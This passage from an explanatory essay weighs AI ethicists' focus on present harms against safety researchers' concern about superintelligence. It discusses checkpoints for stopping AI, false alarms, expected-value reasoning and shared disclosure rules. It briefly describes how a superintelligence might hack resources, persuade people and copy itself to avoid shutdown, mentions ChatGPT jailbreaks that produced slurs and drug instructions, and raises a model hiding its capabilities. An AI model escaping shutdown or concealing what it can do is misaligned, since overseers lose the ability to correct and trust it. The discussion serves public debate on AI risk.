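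Others expect to have opportunities to stop AI along the way, which Swoboda and colleagues call checkpoints. People could decide not to build a superintelligence, as Steven Pinker advises. They could deny it weapons, or keep control of the factories and power stations it needs, as Richards and colleagues expect. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people who misuse AI.

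Swoboda and colleagues place little trust in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, persuade people to help it, and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This argument holds for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, but an AI that was brilliant at research and poor at persuasion might well fail at one of these steps. The earliest checkpoint would work only if developers recognised a dangerous system before building it and all of them then stopped. No leading company joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested.

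### The case for waiting

Preparing too early may mean preparing for the wrong technology. The EU's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed it. Bostrom's 2014 book, which shaped much of the early work on AI safety, came out before language models became important. El Louadi goes further and says that nobody can design controls for a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

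Vague rules also cause problems. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what the pause letter meant by systems "more powerful than GPT4". Newsom gave a related reason for his veto, saying that a bill aimed at the largest models overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

This is a stronger argument against detailed early rules than against early preparation. A regulator doesn't need to know what the models of 2035 will look like to hire people who understand AI, demand records of how companies train and test their models, and require reports of serious accidents.

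False alarms are the next danger. Jecker and colleagues retell a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head and decides that the earth is breaking up. The other animals flee with it until a lion stops them from running into the sea. Governments that panic about AI might likewise cause harm by giving up useful medicines or handing emergency powers to the wrong people.

People are also less likely to believe a warning when earlier ones haven't come true. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster may have made no mistake if none comes, but many people will remember only that she warned them and nothing happened. Warnings of extinction may also be ineffective from the start. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine.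 They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, so a campaigner who fears extinction may do better by talking about present harms.

The most fundamental objection is that if any chance of preventing extinction counts, however small, the size of the possible loss can outweigh everything else. Suppose 10^15 people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save a million lives on average (10^15 × 10^−9), so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 100,000 people this year. There is always another such project, and no budget is large enough to fund them all. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in risk, or even tell whether the project lowers the risk or raises it.

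Müller and Spielkamp think this reasoning makes cooperation impossible, because a person who accepts it can never treat a violation of someone's rights today as equally important. They also object to adding up dignity and justice as if they were quantities. These are strong reasons to reject a policy justified by multiplying a tiny probability by a vast future population.

The case for preparing for superintelligence doesn't have to rest on future generations. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%. If such AI has a 13% chance of arriving within ten years, as a median fifty years away implies, the combined chance is about 0.65%. Multiplied by the eight billion people alive today, that is an average of 52 million deaths. The 5% is a guess by people with no record of forecasting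 such things, and it could easily be ten times too high. Even then, the average would be about five million deaths, which is far more than enough to justify some research and a few well-staffed regulators, though not unlimited spending. Häggström, who used to argue from future generations, now thinks it simpler and more persuasive to say that AI could kill people who are alive today.

Jecker and colleagues argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which they think are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. Someone who disagrees needs to explain why AI is the more likely threat. The usual explanation is that superintelligence could arrive soon, so the dispute again depends on the forecasts.

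### Working on both

Many of the critics don't want people to ignore superintelligence. Jecker and colleagues end by asking for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously along with other problems, and AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously too. On the safety side, Häggström writes that his colleagues almost never object to AI ethicists' work, only to their demand that talk of extinction stop. He cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who stressed in 2019 how much the two fields overlap.

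Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Scott Alexander gave a practical reason for people worried about AI's present harms to unite with those worried about its future dangers. Users had already found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. Alexander concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs. He argued that this was bad news both for people who wanted less racist AI now and for people who feared being killed by AI in twenty years.

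Present harms may also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways existing systems could worsen dangers from other sources. Müller and Spielkamp describe one such path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't respond to a grave threat. They complain that longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a machine with the wrong goals. Nobody knows how likely it is, but the possibility gives people who care only about extinction a reason to care about biased policing.

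Work on present harms is not necessarily enough to prepare for extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or badly informed, so correcting those faults would also remove the extreme risks. They reply that people would still have to study the extreme cases to find out which faults matter most. A company could treat its workers well, document its data and remove all bias from a model, and still be unable to tell whether the model was hiding what it could do.

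The programmes overlap most clearly on disclosure. In 2023 the "Stochastic Parrots" group asked for laws requiring companies to document their data and models, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic show why forecasters need something similar. The two camps would want different documents, since an artist wants to know whether her pictures are in the training data and METR wants to know how fast the next model is improving. But a single law, enforced by a single regulator, could require both.

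In 2026 ethicists continued to write about power and control. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief 194* (mid-2026) reviewed reports from the UN, Stanford and the OECD by asking who builds AI, who depends on it and who decides. It argued that whether AI serves the public depends on whether people can shape, limit and refuse it. In September Arvind Narayanan, a long-standing critic of inflated claims about AI, moved closer to the safety side on one point by favouring regulation of fully automated AI research.

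How much the events of that year should change an ethicist's mind depends on why she put present harms first. If she did so because she thought superintelligence was at least fifty years away, METR's findings and the forecasts that followed are a reason to reconsider. If she was worried about companies that nobody can hold to account, the same events strengthen her case, because by November the public had never seen three of the most capable models in the world.
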